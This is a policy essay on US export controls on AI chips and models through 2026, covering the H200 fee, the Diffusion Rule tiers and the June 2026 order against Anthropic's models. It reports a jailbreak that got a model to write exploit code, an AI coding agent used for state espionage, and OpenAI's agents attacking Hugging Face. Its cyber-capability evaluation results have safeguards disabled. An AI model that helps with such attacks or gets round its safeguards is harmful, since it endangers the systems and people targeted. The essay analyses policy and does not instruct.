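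A shortage also hurts civilian buyers more than military ones. If smuggling doubles the price of a chip, a start-up that needs 10,000 may have to give up its plans, while a missile laboratory that needs sixteen can pay the higher price. The Chinese government can also give its own laboratories priority.

A leaky control does more to keep an American lead than to prevent an attack, which is awkward for defenders of the controls because foreigners can accept the aim of preventing an attack more easily. The defenders' best reply is that some military uses need a great many chips, such as analysing satellite images of a whole ocean or running thousands of AI agents at once. This is plausible, but extending it to civilian models that the military adopts would again mean treating almost any Chinese AI company as a military supplier.

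### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics say the controls will undermine their own aims, because a country that can't buy chips will learn to make them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. It also cites a CSIS report on Chinese companies that redesign their products to avoid American parts. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that export controls have had little lasting success in stopping technology from spreading.

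The usual reply, which Anthropic also makes, is that Beijing had already chosen to become self-reliant. The best evidence for this is that Beijing limited imports of American chips even when it could buy them. After the United States lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI. It also rationed the H200. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent were each understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside the Chinese mainland. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

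Beijing's refusals show that offering more chips might not make China dependent on them. But the controls may still have influenced its choice, since Beijing may have learned from three years of American restrictions not to rely on American suppliers. The refusals may also have been a bargaining tactic. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests that China may have been holding out for a more powerful chip, the B30A.

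China's push to make its own AI chips has not so far enabled it to catch up with Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations generously assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's output would equal only about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Because Nvidia's output is growing faster, China can become more self-reliant and still fall further behind.

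The Council attributes much of Huawei's difficulty to the controls on chipmaking machines, which have kept SMIC, the Chinese company that makes its chips, on an older manufacturing process. SemiAnalysis, less pessimistic about China, found that Huawei had relied on a stock of TSMC-made chips in 2024 and 2025, but forecast that SMIC would soon have enough capacity to replace them. Either way, refusing to sell China chips gives Huawei more customers, while refusing to sell it machines limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. The self-reliance objection is therefore much stronger against the controls on chips than against those on machines.

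Rhodium Group's figures show how much depends on whether strict enforcement speeds up Chinese production. If strict enforcement would cause that production to grow strongly, while the transactional policy would keep it weak, the ratio in 2030 would be 5 under either policy, and strict enforcement would have given the United States a larger lead for only a few years. If Chinese production would be the same under both policies, strict enforcement would give the United States a higher ratio throughout. Someone who expects the decisive advances in AI before 2030 might prefer the strict policy in both cases.

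### Selling the H200 for a charge

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. This seems hard to reconcile with the claim that such chips were too dangerous to sell, because a fee does not make them less dangerous.

The charge is an import duty. The January 2026 proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) imposes a 25% duty on certain advanced chips entering the United States. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic purposes, so the duty falls on chips not intended for use in the United States, as White & Case notes. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export goods, but the proclamation does not allow this.

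The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, where a laboratory also has to test samples. Chips made in Taiwan therefore went through the United States on their way to China, which let the government collect its 25%, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai would not have owed American import duty. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain the detour.

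The official reasons are hard to reconcile. The proclamation justifies the duty on the grounds that imported chips threaten national security when they don't help build up American industry. But these chips enter the country largely because the Bureau's rule requires it, and they leave again once a laboratory has tested them.

The best defence of the policy is that its other conditions deal with the danger, and that the charge is only the government's share of a sale that had become acceptable. Selling a limited number of chips to known buyers can be acceptable even if unlimited sales to unknown buyers would be dangerous. The seller has to certify that the sale breaks no rule on military buyers, and its application must list remote users connected with any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Technology had also advanced. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter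 GPUs?* rates the H200 only marginally above Huawei's best chip, and Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". Limited sales might also slow China's progress towards making its own chips if they take customers from Huawei.

Charging for something harmful is consistent with wanting less of it. Governments tax pollution because each extra ton does a little damage, and the tax makes companies emit less. A charge on chips could work the same way if the worry is China's total computing power, since each chip adds a little to it. It works badly if the worry is that someone will design a weapon, because a 25 percent higher price would hardly deter a weapons laboratory. The charge therefore makes most sense as part of a policy of keeping a lead over China.

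Several of the other conditions protect American customers' supply of chips but would do nothing to stop a buyer in China from misusing one. Under these conditions, sales to China may not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that American customers need.

One way to test the government's sincerity is to ask whether it would have granted the same licences, on the same conditions, without the charge. If so, the charge is just a tax, and the conditions have to justify the policy. If not, the government was willing to accept the danger for money, and it can't honestly tell the university in Wuhan that its order was too dangerous to fill. The evidence is mixed. The Bureau wrote detailed conditions that have nothing to do with revenue. But the president presented the sales and the charge as one bargain, and the reasons that ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License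 Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him giving are American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers.

An official with bad motives can still adopt a good policy, so failing this test wouldn't prove that the sales were wrong. But the charge also creates a problem, because a government that earns money from exceptions has a reason to keep a restriction after the danger has passed, and to grant exceptions while the danger remains. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter. A 25% duty on that amount would be $600 million, which is enough to matter.

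Nvidia then stopped the shipments in November 2026. It gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The government's enforcement of the controls may be a better guide to its sincerity than the charge. Rhodium Group describes reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau. The department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, after the reports came out. Officials can have good reasons to pause an investigation, such as weak evidence, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among those pressing for action. But if the department delayed because a large company asked it to, the university in Wuhan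 could fairly complain that the government enforced the rule more strictly against the university than against a suspected smuggler.

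## Model weights and access to running models

Some reasons for keeping technology at home don't apply to model weights. In a shortage, the United States might keep chips for its own hospitals, as a country in a famine might keep its grain. It can't justify withholding weights this way, because Americans would still have the model if a university in Wuhan got a copy.

Patents and copyrights let inventors and authors exclude people who haven't paid, even when the work costs almost nothing to copy, because otherwise fewer people would bear the cost of creating it. An AI developer can defend keeping its weights private in the same way. But this argument supports charging the university for the weights, and an export control blocks the sale even if the customer is willing to pay. To justify the control, the government has to argue that someone might use the model to do harm, or that the United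 States would lose an advantage that depends on others not having the model.

Copying is also hard to reverse, which favours caution. Suppose a government delays the publication of a model's weights for six months while experts test whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. If it wouldn't, people have lost six months' use of the model. If it would, the delay has prevented the release of copies that officials could never have recovered. Waiting therefore has some value even if officials think the model is probably harmless. It has much less value if nobody tests the model during the delay, or if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

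### Publishing, transferring and answering

A developer in California can let foreigners benefit from its model in at least three ways:

- *Publishing the weights.* Anyone can download the file, run it on their own chips and train away its safeguards. The developer doesn't know who has it.
- *Transferring the weights privately.* The developer might send them to a data centre in Johor that promises to guard them. It knows who holds the file and can sue over a broken contract, but it can't undo a theft.
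- *Answering prompts.* A foreign user sends a question over the internet and gets the model's reply, while the weights stay in California. The developer can refuse dangerous requests, keep records and close the account.

Irreversibility is a strong reason for caution about publishing weights, but a much weaker reason for refusing to answer prompts, because a developer can stop answering them within hours. A single reply can still do lasting damage if it contains working attack code. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, using its coding agent to try to spy on about thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), and the group broke into a small number of its targets. So remote access can help an attacker a good deal. But Anthropic could detect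 the campaign because the model was running on a service it controlled. If the group had downloaded the weights, it could have worked without Anthropic observing it.

American controls have almost reversed this ranking of risks. The January 2025 rule restricted private transfers of weights but not their publication, and the June 2026 order restricted the use of models to answer prompts.

### The weights control of January 2025

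The AI Diffusion Rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, while a developer with 32,000 such chips running at 40% of their top speed would take about three months.

The rule exempted open-weight models because the Bureau of Industry and Security judged that the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks for the time being. As written, the rule let a company publish a model's weights for anyone to download, including the Chinese army, but required a licence to send them privately to a hospital in Lima. The exemption was easier to defend because no open-weight model was known to have passed the threshold at the time, but it left the Bureau with no way to stop the release of the first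 one that did.

Another weakness of the threshold was that training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer with more efficient training methods could have made a leading model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and the control would not have covered it.

The weights control stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until its repeal in November 2026. On ChinaTalk, Chris McGuire said it was odd that the government was ignoring one control on AI models while introducing another. But the old control would not have served the new one's purpose, because it didn't cover customers who only send prompts and never receive the weights.

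### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, to help them defend computer systems. Three days later a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Americans at home could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

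The Commerce Department can use an "is informed" letter like this one to impose a licence requirement on one company privately and with immediate effect. It had often used such letters for chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason, though it cited a rule about exports that foreign military-intelligence services might use. Most of what is known about the reason comes from officials and Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly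 the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. No tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that probably no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

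Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that two weeks of testing with the government and Amazon supported the company on the first point. Several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test because the other models were publicly available.

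On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that other departments had not had to review it.

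The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the original order until 30 June, when Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models. The public got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests.

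If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault, supporters of the order can say that it worked, since it led to a better filter. That filter protects people from American attackers as well as foreign ones. The government had a reason to demand it, or a pause for everyone until it was ready, but not to treat Canadians differently from Americans.

Some observers suspected that the government issued the order because of a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Rozenshtein notes that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order. However, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. This makes it less likely that a grudge was the only motive, though OpenAI received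 a request rather than an order.

Allied governments had reason to be annoyed. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. Henna Virkkunen, the EU official in charge of technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call … for Europe". Cameron Kerry quotes her in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) and compares the episode to 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary and Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. The June 2026 order was similar because it applied an American security rule to people in allied countries solely on the basis of their nationality.

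### Whether a reply is an export

If a student in Toronto asks Fable 5 to fix a spreadsheet, she gets a few lines of text. To require a licence for this exchange, the Commerce Department has to say what Anthropic exported to her. Rozenshtein considers three possible answers.

The first is the weights, which are clearly technology, but the student never receives them. A control on weights would mainly have affected foreign engineers at Anthropic, including some who might have had to repair the safeguards.

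A model's reply could also be an export. The export regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, so instructions for building a cyber-weapon might well count, but a corrected spreadsheet wouldn't. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter named the models and not any particular kind of reply.

That leaves access to the running model, which is apparently what the department meant to control. Harvard Law Review doubts that access amounts to the "release" of technology that the regulations require. In 2016 the Bureau explained that potential access alone is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), three of the Bureau's advisory opinions also treat remote use of software as outside its powers.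 The House of Representatives evidently agreed, since in January 2026 it passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the Bureau authority over remote access.

The department's best reply is that access allows distillation, which might gradually reveal what the weights contain. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which they mostly can't. An expert can laboriously work back from object code to something like the source, yet the Bureau doesn't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is good but imperfect, because distillation may be much more practical than reconstructing source code. But distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so limiting how many one customer may ask, and checking for groups of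 accounts acting together, would deal with it without shutting out the student in Toronto.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The November 2026 rule on remote access avoids this legal problem because it attaches the licence requirement to chips. It also applies only to customers who get a large amount of computing power, whereas the June order had no minimum. Anthropic therefore needed a licence even to help a Canadian with a spreadsheet, at a time when a Chinese company could still lawfully rent thousands of advanced chips in Malaysia.

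### Nationality as a proxy for danger

Officials often have to use something they can observe as a proxy for something they can't, just as an insurer charges young drivers more because it can't tell which of them are reckless. Whether nationality is a good proxy for danger depends on how closely the two are related and on whether the government could assess danger more directly.

Suppose a million people in the United States use a model, and 50,000 of them are foreigners without permanent residence. Suppose also that one in 10,000 of the other users would use it for a serious attack, and that the foreigners are three times as likely to do so. I know of no evidence for that higher rate, so it may overstate how well the proxy works. Shutting the foreigners out would stop 15 attackers and leave 95, while also refusing 49,985 harmless people. A filter that recognises attempts to break into computers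 would apply to all 110 attackers.

The order covered exports to every foreign country and releases to foreign persons inside the United States, so it restricted access by both location and nationality. Restricting by location has some justification, since American police usually can't arrest an attacker in Wuhan. This doesn't justify restricting by nationality, because a Chinese engineer on a work visa in San Francisco is as easy to arrest as her American neighbour, yet only the engineer needed a licence. Permanent residents didn't need one, although many of them are also Chinese citizens.

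She also has a stronger claim to a full justification than most foreigners. Blake and Nagel thought a state owes less to outsiders because they don't live under its laws as members do. The engineer lives under all of those laws, and her taxes help pay for their enforcement. Because she can't vote or otherwise influence the rule, it is more important for officials to justify it to her.

The argument for treating foreign staff differently inside an AI company is better. A foreign government can threaten an employee's family at home or appeal to her loyalty, and an employee who can copy the weights could do irreversible damage. That is a reason to vet people with access to the weights, including some citizens, who may also have relatives abroad or take bribes. It has little bearing on asking Fable 5 a question, which almost anyone can do without being a spy.

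Excluding foreign staff also has drawbacks. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that some of the people who created and maintain the models are foreign nationals. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) say in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the ban locked most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers have become citizens or permanent residents. But excluding even a few people could matter if they included those who knew how to fix the safeguards.

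The government soon stopped using nationality as the main test. Under the letter of 26 June, a foreign employee of an approved organisation could use Mythos 5, while an American whose employer wasn't on the list still had no guarantee of access. Approving organisations makes more sense, because officials can ask how each one controls its staff and why it wants the model. According to Chatham House, however, all the organisations approved at first were American. A European hospital network or bank may guard its systems just as carefully.

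Another possibility is that officials never meant nationality as a proxy for danger. If Sacks's account is right, they first wanted Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model for everybody. Export law gave them a quick way to pressure the company, and they may have expected it to withdraw the model altogether. This would make the order fairer in its effects than in its wording, because Americans lost access too. But in that case, the government used a law about foreigners to solve a domestic problem, and it should have asked Congress for the power to pause dangerous models regardless of who uses them.

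### When companies exclude customers themselves

Nine months earlier, in September 2025, Anthropic had itself stopped serving companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from China and other places where it doesn't offer its models, even if those companies operate elsewhere. It argued that Chinese law could force such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use its models to help the Chinese military or to train competing models.

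Anthropic's test and the government's order treat the same people differently. A Chinese citizen working for a hospital in San Francisco passes Anthropic's test but would have needed a licence under the order. An American working in California for a subsidiary of a Chinese group fails Anthropic's test, but the order left her free to use the model. Ownership is the more relevant fact if the worry is that Beijing will compel a company to hand something over. Neither test helps much against a lone criminal who wants to attack a power grid.

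Anthropic's ban is also easier to justify than a government's, because the company is declining to supply its own service. The company is like the government laboratory that ignores an order for its spare chips. It doesn't threaten anyone with prison or stop a willing seller from dealing with a willing buyer, so the excluded customer can try another developer.

This defence is weaker if the customer has no other supplier to try. Only a few companies make the leading models, and if they all adopted the same ban, a Singaporean subsidiary might be as thoroughly excluded as if a government had forbidden the sale. It would also have fewer ways to object, since a company needn't invite public comments or answer to a court for an unwise policy. Mixed motives are also a concern, because keeping Chinese developers from training on Claude's answers protects Anthropic's business and may also protect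 national security.

### Encryption and code as speech

The United States had a similar argument in the 1990s about encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The State Department licensed exports of strong encryption as though it were a weapon until 1996, when the Commerce Department took over. American companies often sold foreigners a version with 40-bit keys and kept 128-bit keys for customers at home. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student used a network of computers to try them and found a key in eight days, which gave foreign buyers good reason to look for stronger encryption.

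William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American rules on technologies such as encryption encouraged buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives. He fears the same will happen with AI models. That history is a warning, but leading AI models are harder to replace. A good encryption program took a few mathematicians and an ordinary computer, while a leading AI model can take tens of thousands of chips. Other countries therefore can't develop alternatives as quickly, unless someone who has already trained a leading model gives it away.

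The encryption controls also raised the question of whether a government may require a licence to publish code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued after officials told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal court held in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed and found the licensing scheme unlawful, largely because it gave officials wide discretion without firm deadlines or adequate court review. The full appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules in January 2000. The case therefore left no final ruling on the controls, although another appeals court held later that year, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

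The free-speech argument is weaker for model weights than it was for Bernstein's program. The panel stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and it did not rule on object code. Nobody can learn an author's ideas by reading a trillion numbers, although researchers learn from experimenting with them. The model's replies are text that people read for information, so a ban on answering prompts may raise a more serious free-speech problem than a ban on transferring weights. Legion LegalTech argues in its lawsuit that Fable 5 and its replies are "informational materials", which a separate American law on economic sanctions protects from restriction.

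The panel's complaint about discretion applies well to the June order. Lutnick set no standard for Anthropic to meet, and he could change the list of approved organisations whenever he liked. Such discretion is objectionable even if neither weights nor replies are speech, because a company can't adjust its conduct to a rule that exists only in a minister's judgement, and a foreign user can't tell what would make her acceptable.

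### Open-weight substitutes

CEPA, a think tank, argues that a control achieves little if China already has the capability it is meant to deny. This argument applies to open-weight models, which no American licence can recall. On 13 June 2026, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available without regard to borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release as a response to the order. The advertising may have been, but Z.ai must have trained the model beforehand, so the order brought it customers but did not prompt its development.

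A month later, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and it has since released the weights. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes published their findings on 23 July, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and asked it to turn each into a working attack. They also had it work through a 32-step break-in on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

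| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that took full control, out of 41 | 0 | about 20 |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

These results suggest that CEPA's argument is only partly right. In July 2026, an attacker with unrestricted access to the best closed models would have had a large advantage over one using Kimi K3, so withholding those models could still prevent some attacks. But the assessors found that Kimi K3 could attack small and poorly defended company networks by itself once given initial access. Export controls can no longer keep that ability from anyone with enough chips to run the model. The simulated network had no active defenders, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out, so real break-ins would be harder for all of these models.

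The comparison also leaves out the American models' usual safeguards, because the testers switched off the systems that block dangerous requests to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. An ordinary Fable 5 customer might therefore get less help with a break-in than someone who downloads Kimi K3, even though Fable 5 is more capable. Denying foreigners access to Fable 5 may push a few attackers towards a model that refuses less and that nobody monitors.

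The harm to defenders is clearer. A bank in Frankfurt could legitimately use the best model to find security holes in its own software, and a weaker model will miss some of them. Open-weight models can also help. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used them to fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July. But a bank that has to rely on open-weight models is at a disadvantage against any attacker who has stolen a better model or gained access to one by deception.

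The gap between closed and open-weight models may not last. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI, the British institute, measured the gap in cyber-attack ability in July and concluded that it had shrunk that year. A government that restricts a closed model because of what it can do should therefore compare it with each new leading open-weight model, and lift the restriction once the difference no longer matters. Officials would first need to name the dangerous ability, which Lutnick's letter of 12 June did not do.

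## Countries restricted without being rivals

Nobody expects Malaysia to attack the United States or overtake it in AI, but since November 2026 American law has required a licence to send advanced chips there, unless the buyer is an American company, because some of the chips might end up in China. The arguments about weapons laboratories, abusive police forces and rival powers support this requirement only if restricting Malaysia is a reasonable way to restrict someone else. Even then, Malaysians can ask what they should get in return for putting up with the restriction.

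### The tiers of the Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), issued in January, sorted every country into one of three tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. All other countries, including India, Brazil, Israel, Singapore and Poland, were in the middle tier.

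For a middle-tier country, the Bureau would normally approve licences until the chips they covered totalled 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, and refuse them after that. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800 TPP, so the limit was almost exactly 50,000 H100s, the figure given in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government could get up to twice that limit by aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy. One company could receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, so the hospital in Lima could have bought its hundred chips after signing a certificate.

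Large data-centre companies could apply for advance approval as "validated end users". The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that middle-tier companies had to meet strict requirements on ownership, staff and physical security. Once they were approved, their chips didn't count towards the national limit. Companies from the top tier could get a broader approval, but could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside top-tier countries, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

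The risk of diversion explains part of this system. According to Gibson Dunn, the American government thought none of the middle-tier countries had yet adopted export controls like its own. Chips are more likely to be diverted from a country that doesn't control their re-export, even if its government is friendly.

But diversion doesn't explain why the Bureau limited validated middle-tier companies to clusters about 12 months behind what it thought the most advanced models would need. A Polish company that had passed every security check would still have had to stay about a year behind. The United States apparently wanted to stay ahead of its friends as well as its rivals. A defender of the limit could say that weights trained abroad stay abroad, where spies might steal them or a future government might seize them. That is a serious worry, but a company could fairly object that it had already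 met the Bureau's security requirements.

The White House said the limit would keep American technology available to foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same limit as Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000, so Luxembourg could have about 2,000 times as many chips per person. An equal limit makes little sense as a way to meet people's needs, but it does make sense as a way to prevent anyone from building one enormous cluster, which is no less dangerous in a populous country.

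### A "higher-than-normal" risk

The November 2026 rule repealed the tiers and singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security says "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The reasoning is partly the same as before, because chips might pass through countries that mean no harm. But the Diffusion Rule treated every country outside a short list of allies as a risk. The bureau now claims to have found a particular problem in five countries, which is a better kind of reason for restricting them if the finding is sound.

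The older rule treated third countries better in one respect, because it set a clear limit on how much each could have. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) included a dashboard for tracking how much of each country's limit was left. A data-centre company in São Paulo could plan around that limit, even if it was low. The summary of the new rule doesn't specify how much risk is normal or what a country has to do to get off the list.

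Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or trans-ship American AI chips from its territory. Countries were supposedly put in the middle tier because they lacked such controls, yet Malaysia still ended up among the five. The Bureau may think, perhaps rightly, that Malaysia enforces its law badly, but Malaysia has already done part of what Washington wanted and has particular reason to ask what is missing.

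Singapore's reaction is the best documented of the five. A government spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Two ministries said they were studying the details (AsiaOne, 2026, *US chip export control*). Minister Josephine Teo said talks with American officials were under way and Singapore was still investigating Megaspeed, the company suspected of supplying Chinese customers (Stan, 2026, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*). A small trading country that needs American chips has good reason to answer politely, so these statements are weak evidence of whether Singapore thinks the rule is fair.

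The harm may also go beyond paperwork. Experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (2026) expect the curbs to damage the region's reputation and its plans for AI. If investors treat the list as a warning about a whole country, its law-abiding data centre operators will pay more to borrow, even if the Bureau approves every licence they need.

### Equality between states

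Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, makes the main legal objection in Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026). The UN Charter recognises the sovereign equality of states, and a 1986 UN declaration recognises a right to development. Kumar argues that countries increasingly need computing power to develop, so a state that rations it according to its own security preferences can in effect cancel that right. He compares the tiers to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although states could choose whether to join the treaty. He accepts that the controls may serve legitimate security interests. He mainly objects that the United States classified most of the world without negotiating, and that those countries have no right to an explanation and nowhere to appeal.

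Sovereign equality is a weaker argument against the tiers themselves than against American control over chips already in Malaysia. States can have equal legal status and still give some trading partners better terms than others. American control over chips in Malaysia also conflicts with Malaysians' claim to self-determination.

The right to development has little legal force here, because the 1986 declaration isn't binding and the United States cast the only vote against it. Its moral force depends on whether the restriction holds a country back. At roughly $30,000 each, the 50,000 H100s allowed under the limit would cost $1.5 billion, so most poor countries would have run out of money long before reaching it. The limit mattered more to countries such as India and Brazil, which could realistically hope to build large AI industries. Poorer countries may lose more from restrictions on other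 countries, as when a firm in Nairobi has to pay more for computing in Johor.

The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* makes the case from global justice instead of law, using the work of three philosophers:

- *Fair gains.* Aaron James holds that trade must benefit all its participants fairly. Strict patent rules, for example, may be fair between rich countries but unfair to poor ones. Controls aimed at China can likewise disadvantage developing countries that have done nothing wrong.
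- *Equal respect.* Laura Valentini argues that global economic systems coerce people, and that at some point this coercion is incompatible with respecting them equally.
- *Interdependence.* The article extends Charles Beitz's argument about global cooperation to AI infrastructure, because it increasingly works like energy or water, as something an economy can't do without.

The first argument fits third countries best. Brazil opened its market to American goods under shared trading rules, and can reasonably object if it loses some of the gains because of a quarrel between two other countries. The comparison with water is less convincing because chips, unlike rivers, are the product of thousands of people's work.

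The article also denies that governments should "balance" justice against security, because a claim of justice may be strict and not just one more interest to weigh. But people also have a strict claim not to be killed in an unjust attack. If leaving Malaysia unrestricted would help someone carry out such an attack, there are claims of justice on both sides.

### What the United States can reply

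Brazil has no right to H100s as such, and an American official might say that no country has a claim to another country's products. But here too the US government is stopping a willing seller, and it has also encouraged other countries to depend on American technology. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) reports that the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 offered AI hardware and services to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The essay argues that developing countries lease access on such terms instead of acquiring technology they could learn to make themselves, and that switching later is expensive.

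Countries that accepted the American invitation are owed notice and a reasonable chance to adjust, even if they had no original claim to the chips. Suppose a farmer persuades his neighbours to use his irrigation channel, and they never dig their own. He doesn't have to supply them forever, but he can't fairly close the channel in the middle of the growing season because he suspects one of them is selling water to his enemy.

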